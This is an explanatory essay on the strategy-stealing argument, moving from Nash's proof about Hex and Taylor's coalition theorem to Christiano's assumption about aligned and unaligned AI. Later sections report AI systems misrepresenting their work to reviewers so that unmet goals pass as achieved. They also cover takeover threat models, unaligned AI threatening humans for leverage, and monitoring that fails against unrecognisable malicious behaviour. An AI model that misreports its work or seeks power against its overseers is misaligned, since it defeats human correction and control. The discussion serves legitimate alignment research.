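# The strategy-stealing argument, from Nash's proof at Hex to Christiano's assumption about AI

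## Nash's proof at Hex and the conditions it needs

The strategy-stealing argument proves that the second player in certain games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use the same one. The mathematician John Nash applied it to the board game Hex in the late 1940s. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, borrowed the name for the assumption that whatever an AI with its own goals could do to gain lasting influence, a similarly sized group of humans could match by using AI that serves them.

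### The game and where it came from

Hex uses a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells, usually 11×11, with the same number of cells along each side. One player, Blue, has the top and bottom sides, and the other, Red, has the left and right. They take turns putting a stone of their own colour on any empty cell, and stones never move once placed. Blue wins by joining top to bottom with an unbroken chain of blue stones, and Red wins by joining left to right.

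The Danish poet and scientist Piet Hein invented Hex in 1942 and published it that December in the newspaper Politiken under the name Polygon. Nash came to it at Princeton in 1948 or 1949 and wrote up the theory in an internal technical report in 1952. Nash always said he had discovered the game independently. Hein doubted this because several Danes played the game at Princeton in those years.

The usual phrase "Nash's proof" also leaves out Hein's part in the mathematics. Hein designed the game so that exactly one player could connect their sides, and in his notes for a 1943 lecture he already claimed that the first player can in theory always win. Campbell (2004), in *On Optimal Play in the Game of Hex*, credits both men with independently proving both facts. Martin Gardner, whose 1957 column in Scientific American made the game famous, credited Nash with the first-player result, and most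 later writers have followed Gardner.

### The proof

Nash's proof depends on the fact that exactly one player has a winning chain on any full board. Hamkins and Leonessi (2023), in *Infinite Hex is a Draw*, retell an argument for this that the mathematician David Gale gave in 1979. A walker starts at one corner of a full board and follows the lines between the hexagons, keeping red on the left and blue on the right. Three hexagons meet at every junction. The walker arrives between a red one and a blue one, so the colour of the third determines whether to turn left or right. The route never returns to a junction, and the board is finite, so the walk must end at one of the other three corners. Whichever corner that is, the stones along one side of the route connect two opposite edges of the board. The players cannot both have a winning chain, because a red chain from left to right blocks any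 blue chain from top to bottom.

The no-draw result relies on the board's hexagonal cells. On a board of squares, four cells meet at a junction, and, as Cut the Knot's *Hex Can't End in a Draw* explains, the result then depends on what counts as touching. If squares touch only along their edges, a full board may have no winner, but if they also touch at their corners, the two players' chains can cross. Gale showed that the no-draw result is equivalent to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a central result of topology. For a square, the theorem means that any continuous map of the square into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

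Because no full Hex board is a draw, one of the two players has a winning strategy. A strategy is a complete rule, with a move for every position the player could face, and it is winning if it beats every possible line of play by the opponent. Hex is finite and involves no chance, and both players see the whole board, so one can label each full board with its winner and work backwards. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is a win for that player, and otherwise it is a loss. The labels eventually reach the empty board, marking it as a win for either the first player or the second.

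Nash's argument rules out the second of these. *Who Wins Misère Hex?*, by Lagarias and Sleator, gives the argument as follows.

1. Suppose the second player has a winning strategy, S.
2. The first player puts a stone on any cell and then imagines that the cell is still empty. In the imagined game the board is bare and the opponent is about to open, so the first player has become the second player.
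3. From now on the first player follows S, with the colours swapped and the board reflected, so that a plan for joining left to right becomes a plan for joining top to bottom.
4. If S ever calls for the cell that already holds the extra stone, the first player has what S asks for. The new stone goes on any other empty cell, and that cell becomes the one to imagine empty.
5. S wins the imagined game. The real board differs from the imagined one only by an additional stone of the first player's colour, which cannot break a chain, so the first player wins the real game too.

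But S was a winning strategy for the second player, and the two players cannot both win. So no such S exists, and the first player has the winning strategy.

If no other cell is free in step 4, the board is full and the game is already settled. Demer and Selinger (2025) point out in *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* that we can assume play always continues until the board is full, because moves after a win cannot change the winner.

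In Hamkins and Leonessi's version, the first player imagines that the opponent has already placed a stone somewhere, and replies as S would. The imaginary stone belongs to the opponent, and the first player's real opening is no longer arbitrary. Both versions rely on the fact that having more stones on the board is never a disadvantage to their owner.

### Four cells

The 2×2 board is small enough to check by hand. Its four cells form a rhombus, with A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row. B and C, in the blunt corners, each touch all three other cells, while A and D, in the sharp corners, do not touch each other.

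Blue, who needs to join top to bottom, can win by opening at B. That stone is already on the top side, and it touches both C and D on the bottom side. Red can take only one of them, so Blue takes the other to complete the connection. Opening at C works the same way upside down.

If Blue opens at A instead, the stone is on the top side but touches only one bottom cell, C. Red plays C, which lies on the left side and touches both B and D on the right. Blue can take only one of those, so Red takes the other and wins. By symmetry, Blue also loses by opening at D.

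So half of the openings on this board lose, although the proof lets the first player begin anywhere. The stone at A does not harm Blue, who is no worse off than on an empty board with Red to move. But that position is a win for Red, and Blue has used up a turn to reach it. The arbitrary move is harmless only if the second player was winning anyway, which the proof supposes and then refutes. "Begin anywhere" is bad advice for actual play, and it is worse on the next even board, 4×4, where Campbell notes that all but four of the sixteen openings lose.

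### Games that lack one of the conditions

Nash's proof relies on Hex being finite and free of chance, and on three other properties. The game is symmetric, meaning that swapping the players swaps their results and changes nothing else. An extra move never hurts the player who makes it, and there are no draws. Many familiar games lack at least one of these properties.

The proof doesn't work for chess because an extra move can hurt the player who makes it. In a position called zugzwang, the player to move would rather pass, because every legal move makes things worse. Step 2 of the proof therefore fails. Claude Shannon observed in 1950 that a version of the argument would work if the rules allowed passing. White would play a winning first move if there were one and otherwise pass, leaving Black in the same opening position with no winning move either. White would then be sure of at least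 a draw.

Misère Hex shows more clearly why Nash's proof needs extra moves to be harmless. The board and stones are the same as in Hex, but the player who completes a chain loses. Lagarias and Sleator prove that the first player wins when the number of cells along a side is even, and the second player wins when it is odd. The losing player can hold out until every cell has a stone, so whoever has to fill the last cell completes the chain and loses. On an even board, that is the second player. Lagarias and Sleator still use a strategy-stealing argument, but it takes much more care because it is not clear beforehand whether an extra stone helps or hurts. On a 3×3 board, the second player has a winning strategy, so Nash's conclusion is false for a game that differs from Hex by a single rule.

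Unlike chess, Go allows passing, so no one has to make a harmful move. If the scores start level, a first player could steal a winning second-player strategy by passing on the empty board. But since the 1930s, the second player has usually received points as compensation for moving second. These points remove the symmetry that chess has between the players, because a first player who passes gives up the first move without getting the points.

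Hex can lose its symmetry in the same way. If the board has one extra row, one player has a shorter gap to cross and can win no matter who starts. Here the winning strategy is easy to state. Campbell shows it for a 3×4 board, where the cells fall into pairs and the favoured player answers each enemy stone by taking the paired cell. Competitive players deliberately break the symmetry with a swap rule, which lets the second player switch colours after the first stone. Demer and Selinger describe the rule as a way to make the game fairer, given the first player's large practical advantage. In theory, the rule reverses Nash's result, so that the second player can always win, because every opening stone leaves a position that is won for one side or the other and the second player chooses the side.

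Where draws are possible, the argument shows only that the second player has no winning strategy, which leaves either a first-player win or a draw. It applies to tic-tac-toe because an extra mark never hurts, and perfect play there leads to a draw. Draws are also possible in infinite Hex, which Hamkins and Leonessi define on an endless hexagonal plane. Red needs a chain running from the far lower left to the far upper right, and Blue needs one along the other diagonal. Even a full plane may have no winner, for instance when the colours form nested rings around a centre, so that every connected group is finite. Hamkins and Leonessi prove that each player has a strategy that secures at least a draw, whereas on any finite board the first player can force a win.

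### Knowing that a strategy exists, and finding it

Nash's proof does not identify a winning move. It derives a contradiction from the assumption that the second player has a winning strategy, so it gives the first player no actual strategy to copy. Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026), in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*, call the theorem "as elegant as it is unsatisfying". The theorem is also of little help to a player. According to Cut the Knot, a good second player will easily beat a novice who moves first, and Hamkins and Leonessi illustrate their article with a small game they played against each other, which the first player lost.

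In principle a computer can find the winning moves by searching, because the game is finite, but the search grows very fast with board size. In *solving 10x10 hex*, Pawlewicz and Hayward (2013) solved every opening on the 9×9 board, one of which took 110 days on 24 processor threads. They also proved that a central opening wins on 10×10, which took almost 64 days. The number of calls to their solver for the central opening rose from about 20,000 on 8×8 to about 900,000 on 9×9 and 5.8 billion on 10×10. They gave no figure for 11×11, which has roughly 2×10⁵² possible positions.

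Progress since then has been modest. Queen Mary University of London's *Solving 10×10 Hex* (2019) lists two openings solved by Hayward's group, while Fabiano and Hayward's *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (2020) counts four known winning openings on that board. The figures agree if the second also includes each solved opening's image under a half-turn of the board. That still appears to be the record in 2026, since Casco and colleagues write that explicit winning strategies are known only for relatively small boards. Their main result, which Campbell conjectured 22 years earlier, is that the first player on a 5×5 board can guarantee a winning chain of at most seven stones, but no shorter. Demer and Selinger give an explicit winning strategy for the standard 11×11 board, but for a player who starts with two stones already down.

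Some of this difficulty is provable. In 1981 Stefan Reisch showed that deciding who wins from a given Hex position is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows an efficient method for any of them, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. But the result covers arbitrary positions, including contrived ones that never come up in play, whereas strategy stealing is about the empty board.

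In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (2019), Greg Bodwin and Ofer Grossman asked how hard it is to find the winning strategy in games where strategy stealing guarantees a first-player win. They proved the task PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, for two broad families of games. The first consists of games like Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar and each bite removes everything beyond it. The second consists of symmetric games in which players claim cells and each tries to complete a winning set. So, unless all PSPACE problems can be solved efficiently, no efficient general method can turn a strategy-stealing proof into a strategy.

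A particular game may still have a simple winning strategy. Bridg-It, a connection game that Gale invented, has no draws and is a first-player win, like Hex, and the first player can win it by following a simple pairing rule. The two games are closely related. Demer and Selinger show that every Bridg-It position can be rebuilt inside a Hex position, but not the other way round. The hardness results don't rule out an equally simple rule for the empty Hex board, but nobody has found one in more than eighty years of play.

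## The case that a majority with aligned AI keeps its share

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. Unaligned AI pursues its own goals instead of trying, as aligned AI does, to do what the people it serves want. He writes that one might hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources will go to things humans like. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, the 99 groups and the AI should all end up with equal amounts.

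That "if" is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money, computing power or political control. Humans need flexible influence because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips already knows, and can start building paperclip factories at any time. Humans who copied it exactly would also be making paperclips, so the assumption requires that they can gain as much influence as the AI while leaving its final use open.

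### Taylor's theorem

Christiano relies on Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, for the step from equally effective groups to equal shares. Taylor proved a version of this step in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In Taylor's games, n players choose simultaneously from the same list of actions. Their choices determine each player's share, together with X, a fact about the world that the players may not know. No share is negative and the shares add up to 1, which makes the game unit-sum. The game is also symmetric, meaning that if any two players swap actions, they swap shares and nobody else's share changes.

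A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is a probability distribution over combinations of its members' actions, so the members can, for example, toss a coin to decide which action they will all take.

The theorem holds for any whole number k greater than 1. If a coalition has at least (k−1)/k of the players, then for any policies the other players adopt, it has a policy that gives it at least (k−1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever X is.

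1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as a single minority with m members, and call its policy π. The minority has at most 1/k of the players.
2. The majority therefore has at least (k−1)m members. Split them into k−1 teams of m players, and let anyone left over do as they like.
3. Each team draws its actions from π, independently of the other teams and of the minority.
4. There are now k groups of the same size, all playing in the same way. By symmetry they have the same expected share, and this is true for every value of X. Together they cannot expect more than 1, so each expects at most 1/k.
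5. The minority is one of those groups. The majority gets everything else, which is at least (k−1)/k.

Christiano's numbers follow from setting k to 100 and using 1,000 players, each representing a thousandth of the world's resources. The minority has 10 players and the majority has 990, who can form exactly 99 teams of ten. All 100 groups expect the same share, so each expects 1%, and the majority's teams together expect 99%.

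This is a minimum, and in some games a majority can do far better. In Taylor's example, everyone names a number, say from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number divide the total equally. A majority can secretly pick a number at random and all name it. An outsider then has one chance in a thousand of naming the same number, so the outsiders together can expect at most 0.1% of the total. So no minority can count on a share in every such game, and Taylor's guarantees cover only majorities. Christiano similarly says that in the real world a large majority could stop a minority from doing something bad without having to copy it.

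The majority in Taylor's proof has to know π, the policy by which the minority chooses its actions, but not which actions the minority will draw. It does not need to know X, and the teams do as well as the minority even if they have no idea why the minority's policy works. A majority that knew X and could solve the whole game would not need π, at least when the list of actions is finite, because von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees it a single policy that secures the same share against anything the minority does. But solving the whole game may be hopeless in practice, as it is for Hex on a large board.

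Taylor also considers spying, which is probably easier for a small coalition to do to a large one than the reverse. A secret number shared by hundreds of players might well leak. The copying policy is less vulnerable to spying because each team only has to coordinate within itself, as the minority must, and has the same number of members.

Taylor questions what it means to copy another player. In these games every player has the same list of actions, but in the world the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances. A company that owns a lithium deposit should dig, but a rival with no lithium on its land gains nothing by digging there. Taylor therefore suggests treating an "action" as a rule for choosing how to gather resources given one's circumstances. It is not obvious how to infer such a rule from another agent's policy. The company's digging fits both "dig where there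 is lithium" and "buy whatever land the geologists recommend", so a rival could copy the wrong rule. Taylor left this problem for further work.

### Majorities that get less than their share

The theorem does not guarantee that every majority keeps its proportional share. The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gave a counterexample with five players. Each player picks red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays 1, and those who picked the less popular colour split the payments equally. If all five pick the same colour, nobody pays.

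Suppose two of the players form a coalition and pick one red and one blue. The other three have only two responses that matter.

- They all pick the same colour, say blue. That makes four blues and one red, so the red player collects 4. The pair gains 4 and loses 1, for a profit of 3, and the trio loses 3.
- They split, say two blue and one red. That makes three blues and two reds, so each red player collects 1.5. The pair gains 1.5 and loses 1, for a profit of 0.5. The trio loses 2 and gains 1.5, so it is down 0.5.

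The trio loses either way, even if it sees the pair's choices before making its own. Adding 1 to each player's result and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game, in which the players with the less popular colour share the whole total. The trio gets nothing in the first case and half in the second, so it makes up 60% of the players but can get at most 50% of the shares.

Taylor's theorem guarantees exactly that much. Three fifths is more than a half but less than two thirds, so the largest k that applies is 2, and the guaranteed share is one half. Two members of the trio can copy the pair, but the third has no partner for a second copy and only makes one of the colours more popular. Armstrong's versions with more colours show that the guaranteed share cannot be raised in general. With ten colours and 29 players, a coalition of 19, almost two thirds of the players, gets only half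 of the total if the other ten each pick a different colour.

None of this weakens Christiano's example much, because the 99% divides evenly into copies of the 1%. Even when there is a remainder, it hardly matters if the minority is small. Against a minority of 1.5%, the floor is 65/66, or about 98.48%, compared with a proportional share of 98.5%. The gap is serious only when the minority is large, for example if unaligned AI held 40% of resources.

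The colour game also shows that the theorem is about a coalition's total. When the trio splits two and one, one member gets half of everything and the other two get nothing, so the three must be willing to share. Two of them might do better by abandoning the third and forming a pair.

### How far the comparison with Hex goes

Nash's proof, Taylor's theorem and Christiano's claim differ on nearly every point that one could list about a game.

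| | Hex | Taylor's games | The claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two | Any number, in coalitions | Many groups of humans and AIs |
| Order of play | Alternating turns | Everyone at once | No fixed order |
| Result | One side wins | Shares of a fixed total | Influence over the long-run future |
| Advantage | An extra stone | More players | More resources |
| Strategy to copy | One that the second player is supposed to have | The minority's actual policy | Whatever an unaligned AI could do |
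| Conclusion | The first player can win | The majority can get at least (k−1)/k | Humans roughly keep their share |

The arguments about Hex and AI both rely on symmetry. If two parties are in the same position, whatever one can achieve, the other can achieve too. In Hex one can check this by looking at the board, and Taylor includes it in the definition of the game. For AI it is an empirical claim, roughly that a given amount of resources will bring humans as much influence as it would bring an unaligned AI.

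Taylor's proof gives the majority a strategy to follow once it knows π, whereas Nash's proof is by contradiction, so nobody ever uses the stolen strategy. Taylor also does not need Nash's condition that an extra stone never hurts. Leftover players may be useless, as the third member of the trio was, but they cannot reduce the majority's share below its floor because no share is negative.

The arguments also differ in how much a small advantage secures. In Hex, one extra stone is enough to win the whole game, because a draw is impossible. In Taylor's theorem, a small advantage in numbers guarantees at most a small advantage in shares, and may not even guarantee that. Christiano's claim resembles Taylor's theorem here, since it leaves the unaligned AI with roughly its original 1%.

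### Why the assumption might hold, and what it is for

Christiano says there is no clean argument for the assumption, and defends it as a plausible default that people should drop if they find enough ways for it to fail. Part of his case is that the long-run outcome depends on what is possible and on how much weight different preferences carry. He thinks our actions hardly affect what is possible, because that mostly depends on facts about distant stars. Colonising space sooner would bring in more resources, but human decisions change the date only by decades, which is little compared with the millions of millennia that astronomical events take. If he is right, then apart from the danger of extinction, the contest is mostly over the weights. That would make it something like a unit-sum game, though critics dispute that it is one.

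Most ways of gathering resources look easy to copy. Christiano writes that an aligned AI could do exactly what an unaligned one does, except that the money goes into a different bank account. Other strategies help one's allies, such as preferring to do business with people who share one's values. A group can copy this only if its values are at least as common, so a majority can copy a minority but not the reverse.

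He is less sure about politics. In a parliament with obscure rules, some manoeuvre might favour one set of values and be useless to anyone else. Humans might then need the option of setting up a different parliament, and he is unsure whether they could match the manoeuvre even with that option.

If the assumption holds and humans control most of the resources, alignment researchers have an easier job, because aligned AI only has to be as good as unaligned AI. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote in a comment under Christiano's post that one might otherwise think it has to be better, since it must cope with people who do not know what they want while unaligned AI pursues one particular goal. Christiano says the assumption lowers the goalposts, which is an important part of why he thinks people can solve alignment.

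Shah was puzzled about how the world would arrive at a 99% to 1% split. In the scenarios that usually worry him, people fail to solve alignment, deploy unaligned AI anyway, and lose the majority of resources to it. The split makes more sense as a starting point if people have mostly solved alignment and a few unaligned systems appear through accident or malice. This limits the argument, because Taylor's theorem guarantees nothing to humans who begin as the minority.

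The word "assumption" also caused some confusion. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented under the post that it seemed to be more of a goal for researchers to make true. Christiano replied that he meant a premise for other arguments, as in "under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would lead to an acceptable outcome", though he agreed that the research goal could use a separate name. Dai thought the goal was worth pursuing only if it was not too hard to reach and if keeping influence would get people most of what they really want. Otherwise, he thought it might be better to seek a lead large enough to prevent unaligned AI, or to get the world's governments to coordinate.

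Dai also noticed that people, himself included, mixed up the narrow claim that humans can keep their influence with the broader claim that things will then turn out well. Humans could keep their influence and things could still go badly if some momentous decisions have to be made early, before anyone has done much thinking, because influence saved for later may come too late to help.

### What "stealing" means

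Dai and Christiano also argued about how an aligned AI would get the strategy. An unaligned AI might have a long-term plan that its aligned rival cannot observe or understand. Christiano answered that the aligned AI "just uses whatever procedure the unaligned AI originally used to find that strategy", rather than watching its rival and copying its moves. Dai, who had not realised that "strategy stealing" was an established term in game theory, suggested "strategy matching" as a better name. Christiano pointed out that strategy stealing doesn't usually involve actual stealing.

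This idea differs from Taylor's and is in one way better, because each AI plans from its own position and nobody has to know the other side's policy or adapt it to new circumstances. But Taylor's proof no longer covers the case directly. The argument now requires the two AIs to be equally good at planning even though they have different goals.

Dai doubted that they would be. An unaligned AI has a fixed final goal and searches for plans that achieve it. The kind of AI that Christiano wanted to build serves its users' short-term preferences and is corrigible, meaning its users stay in control and can correct it. It has no fixed final goal, so it cannot run literally the same search. Christiano replied that such an AI would look directly for ways to gain flexible influence. Even if it understood nothing about its user, it should do no worse than an AI told to find a strategy useful for a variety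 of long-term goals. He said the assumption was that good plans for shaping the future can be translated into plans for flexible influence.

Users may not recognise the value of some resources, such as a strategic location, a reputation, or a technology that takes years to develop. An AI that relies on its users to decide what is worth having would then fall behind one that does its own planning. Christiano thought this need not happen, because a user who expects other agents' resources to prove more useful would want the AI to pursue the same ones.

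Dai replied with an analogy to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human player can see that the opponent is taking up better positions but can't use that knowledge to get equally good ones. The player can only keep up by letting their own AI make every decision and play to win, ignoring the player's ideas about how to win. The player loses nothing by this in chess, because everybody knows what winning is, but it is much riskier when people have yet to work out what they want and their guidance is supposed to keep the AI safe.

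Christiano replied to the general objection, though not to the chess example, by explaining what he meant by a short-term preference. He had in mind something more like "make me money, and then make sure I remain in control of the company and its profits", or better still, "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than "start a car company". The human sets the aim and leaves the method to the AI, much as the chess player would by telling it to win.

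Dai objected that Christiano's earlier essays had described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a particular bug. He suspected that a vague term let Christiano think of narrow preferences when arguing that the AI would be safe and of broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano replied that the narrow methods were only one step in training. The finished AI would learn from an even smarter AI, whose view of which resources matter would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know. He added that "preferences" meant what users would prefer on reflection, which may differ from what they say now. He needed this reading because users may not be able to tell whether they are still in control.

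Christiano has an answer to the chess example if an AI can work out what its users would prefer on reflection. The AI can play moves that its users would never have found, and they don't have to understand each one. But their safety then depends on the AI's estimate of a judgment they have not yet made, and they cannot check that estimate just by consulting their present opinions. When Dai pressed him on this, Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, which nobody has clearly defined, and said this seemed like the main way to fail.

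## Christiano's eleven ways the assumption could fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and says how much most of them worry him. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, reviewed the post a year later and called the list a "grab-bag". In another comment, Lukas Finnveden grouped most of the eleven by cause: influence is easier to gather for some goals than for others, the real world is not a game with a fixed total, and people want things other than long-run influence.

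One item fits none of these causes. Civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations, and some of our influence may come from what happens there. Christiano expects that share of our influence to be small and sees no obvious reason why strategy-stealing would fail.

### Goals that are easier to hand to an AI or an institution

Christiano lists AI alignment first and calls it the most important way strategy-stealing is likely to fail. If people can build smart AI but can't align it, they can't necessarily use it to gain flexible influence. Suppose every smart AI inevitably wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Then building one is a good strategy for someone who wants paperclips, but people with other goals can't steal that strategy.

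On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano put the expected loss at 10–20% of humanity's potential, and close to 100% if people failed at alignment completely. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By this he meant a situation in which AI systems with their own goals control what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published a week later, he put the risk at about 10% over the next year, and significantly higher if developers move as fast as they can without precautions. He also thinks that no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence. Without that control, humans would not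 have the aligned AI that strategy-stealing requires.

The companies' own assessments are less alarming, but they don't show that anyone has solved alignment. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low. Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that judgment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it redacted nothing.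 Their reason matters more for strategy-stealing than their verdict, because humans need aligned AI that is as capable as any rival's, and a model that is safe because it is weak doesn't meet that need.

Alignment training does change how models behave, but often only in situations like the ones in training. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar limit to midtraining, in which a model learns from extra documents before its final training. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. In more realistic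 chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents were about aligned or misaligned AI. OpenAI presents these as early results, and they concern one model and one technique.

Developers who cannot align an AI might still contain it by monitoring what it does. *Returning to ARC*, named after the Alignment Research Center that Christiano founded, argues that monitoring fails once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen, but many methods would probably fail together, and plausibly before AI is broadly superhuman.

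Institutions can raise a similar problem without any AI. Values have an advantage if it is easier to build effective institutions around them. Christiano imagines a society that ends up serving generalised versions of short-term metrics because large groups work much better that way. He considers this a real problem but a smaller one than AI alignment, since institutions are still much weaker than the people in them. A company of 10,000 employees may be smarter than any one person, but most of its influence goes towards wages and dividends. Bureaucracies can drift away from what any individual wants, but they are bad at defending themselves and acquiring resources. He is somewhat optimistic that the same principles will help align both institutions and AI.

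Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, turned the idea that some values have an advantage into a property of a single AI system or its training method. He calls an AI compatible with strategy-stealing if it is about equally good at pursuing any of the values people might give it. An AI can try its best to do whatever its owner asks and still be better at pursuing some values than others.

To compare an AI's skill at different goals, Hubinger adapts a measure of optimisation power from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field. The measure ranks every possible course of action from best to worst according to some goal, then finds the top slice from which a random pick would do as well, on average, as the AI does. If that slice is a fraction q of all the possibilities, the AI's optimisation power is −log₂ q bits. The top half gives 1 bit, the top quarter 2 bits, and the top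 thousandth about 10. Hubinger's condition is that the AI's optimisation power should have a small standard deviation across the goals that people might want it to pursue.

Measuring in bits allows an AI's performance on easy and hard goals to be compared, because the score depends on how few alternatives would have done better, not on how much the AI achieved. An AI could score 10 bits on a goal it barely advances if very few other actions would advance it further. One weakness is that the score depends on how the possible actions are weighted. Hubinger suggests giving more weight to simple ones. Another is that the AI can look far more or less skilled than it is if a large share of actions satisfy a goal equally well.

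Hubinger's example is an AI that does its best at whatever Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, tells it to do. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be in a good state. Suppose the AI manages 20 bits at making money and 5 at improving the world. It then makes money about as well as a plan picked at random from the best millionth of all plans, but improves the world only as well as one picked from the best 1/32. Pichai might give it a great deal of power to make money without realising that his other values will lose out as a result, even though no unaligned AI is involved.

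A commenter asked Hubinger why people couldn't tell such an AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it understands the rest. They could, but a company that did this would fall behind competitors that didn't. Hubinger had already suggested that competition might leave Pichai with little choice.

Hubinger expected the gap because current training methods work best for whatever is easy to measure. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes something like it in present systems. AIs sometimes write up their work in a way that convinces reviewers they have achieved something when they haven't, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. So a good review can be easier to get than actual progress. These are one author's observations from using the models, and nobody has used them to measure the spread in bits.

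### Values that depend on living people

Values can also lose influence because the people who hold them change or die. Christiano's example is a 16th-century nobleman. If he had very specific wishes for the distant future, he had no clear way to act on them, because each later generation would want something different. But if he thought future generations would be wiser and should get what they wanted, he only had to wait and make sure nobody did anything rash.

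Christiano calls the change in values from one generation to the next the most obvious and important way in which strategy-stealing has failed in the past, but he is perhaps ten times less worried about it than about other kinds of value drift. We have our own values because earlier generations gave way to later ones, and he is inclined to give way to the next generation in turn. If we think we are more right than our ancestors, our descendants may be more right than we are. He also thought in 2019 that machines might well make most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing over to the next generation optional. He is more uneasy about stranger changes, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want, which could matter if AI develops more slowly than he expects.

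An aligned AI has to keep people alive, partly because they want to live and partly because they need time to work out what else they want. An unaligned AI, such as one whose only goal is to make paperclips, does not have this constraint and could exploit it by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that humans rely on. But machines depend on complex infrastructure of their own, so the advantage might also go the other way. Christiano sees a long-term problem behind the threat, which is that "do what this human wants" is a simple description of someone's values only while the human is there to consult. He thinks people could put some humans into cold storage and revive them later, though most would be very unhappy with a world that made this necessary. He is almost certain it won't come to that.

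An enemy can also disrupt such an AI without killing the human. If the AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants", the enemy can change what Paul wants. Christiano thinks this is easier to defend against, because people could limit themselves to talking with others under tightly controlled conditions. But many people who would gladly keep a physical distance from anything dangerous might refuse to cut themselves off from others, which is a far greater sacrifice. He says this weakness could become a huge liability if humans turn out to be very easy to manipulate.

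Christiano, crediting Dai, worries that some values are easier to argue for than others. It might be easier to win people over to a simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to subtler, more complicated values. Supporters of the simple ideology could then spread it by persuasion in a way their rivals could not copy. Strong persuasion alone does not break the strategy-stealing assumption, because if AI can argue equally well for anything, the majority can use it too.

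He thinks this asymmetry matters more than human fragility, because it could do damage before AI is powerful. He has mixed feelings about it, as he does about value drift, because he approves of some of the ways arguments change people's minds. But he would not approve if a brute-force search found an argument that happened to convert people to maximising complexity.

Researchers could test whether some values are easier to argue for by having the same AI argue for each of two opposing values to similar, equally undecided audiences. If one value kept winning more converts when the test was repeated with different AIs, Christiano's worry would have some support. It would still be hard to tell whether people adopted that value because it was simple or because it was right.

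### Threats, risks and alliances

Taylor's theorem assumes that the shares always add up to 1, but in the real world people can make the total smaller. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents have one set of values, X, and 1% have another, Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it.

The X-agents cannot copy this. If the world ends, the Y-agents lose their expected 1%, while the X-agents lose 99%. If the X-agents made the same threat, they would risk nearly everything to gain at most another 1%. Whether they should give in to the Y-agents depends on whether they believe the threat and on how many more threats giving in would invite. Christiano has no strong view on how serious the problem is, but could imagine it being a big deal.

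Agents that do not care whether the world survives also have options that more careful agents lack. They can use a productive but dangerous technology, or make a commitment that is useful in bargaining but might lead to disaster. Finnveden adds that small groups have less incentive than large ones to help reduce extinction risk, though they benefit just as much from others' efforts. A small group might therefore put all its resources into growth and leave safety to the majority.

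Christiano doesn't think recklessness is a big deal. It seems to him much easier to cause extinction deliberately than through carelessness. Fewer people are trying to cause it than are careless, but he doesn't think the difference is large enough to make accidents the greater danger. He notes that this depends on present technology and could change, and that he could easily be wrong even now.

Dai pointed out that this answer relies on a danger missing from the list. Some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and could build AI with that goal. Christiano conceded that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. He thought this advantage was similar to recklessness and human fragility, but perhaps worth listing separately. Such people do not need a majority or any lasting influence, so the other 99% gain nothing by copying them and have to stop them instead.

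Another advantage comes from having goals that are easy to write down. Two AIs with explicit goals could agree on a precise compromise between those goals and then pursue it together. Humans who want flexible influence do not yet know what they will do with it, so they have to agree on who will govern whatever they produce together. If unaligned AIs with 1% of resources can form a very efficient coalition, and the humans cannot form 99 others like it, the humans can no longer rely on the numbers in Taylor's theorem.

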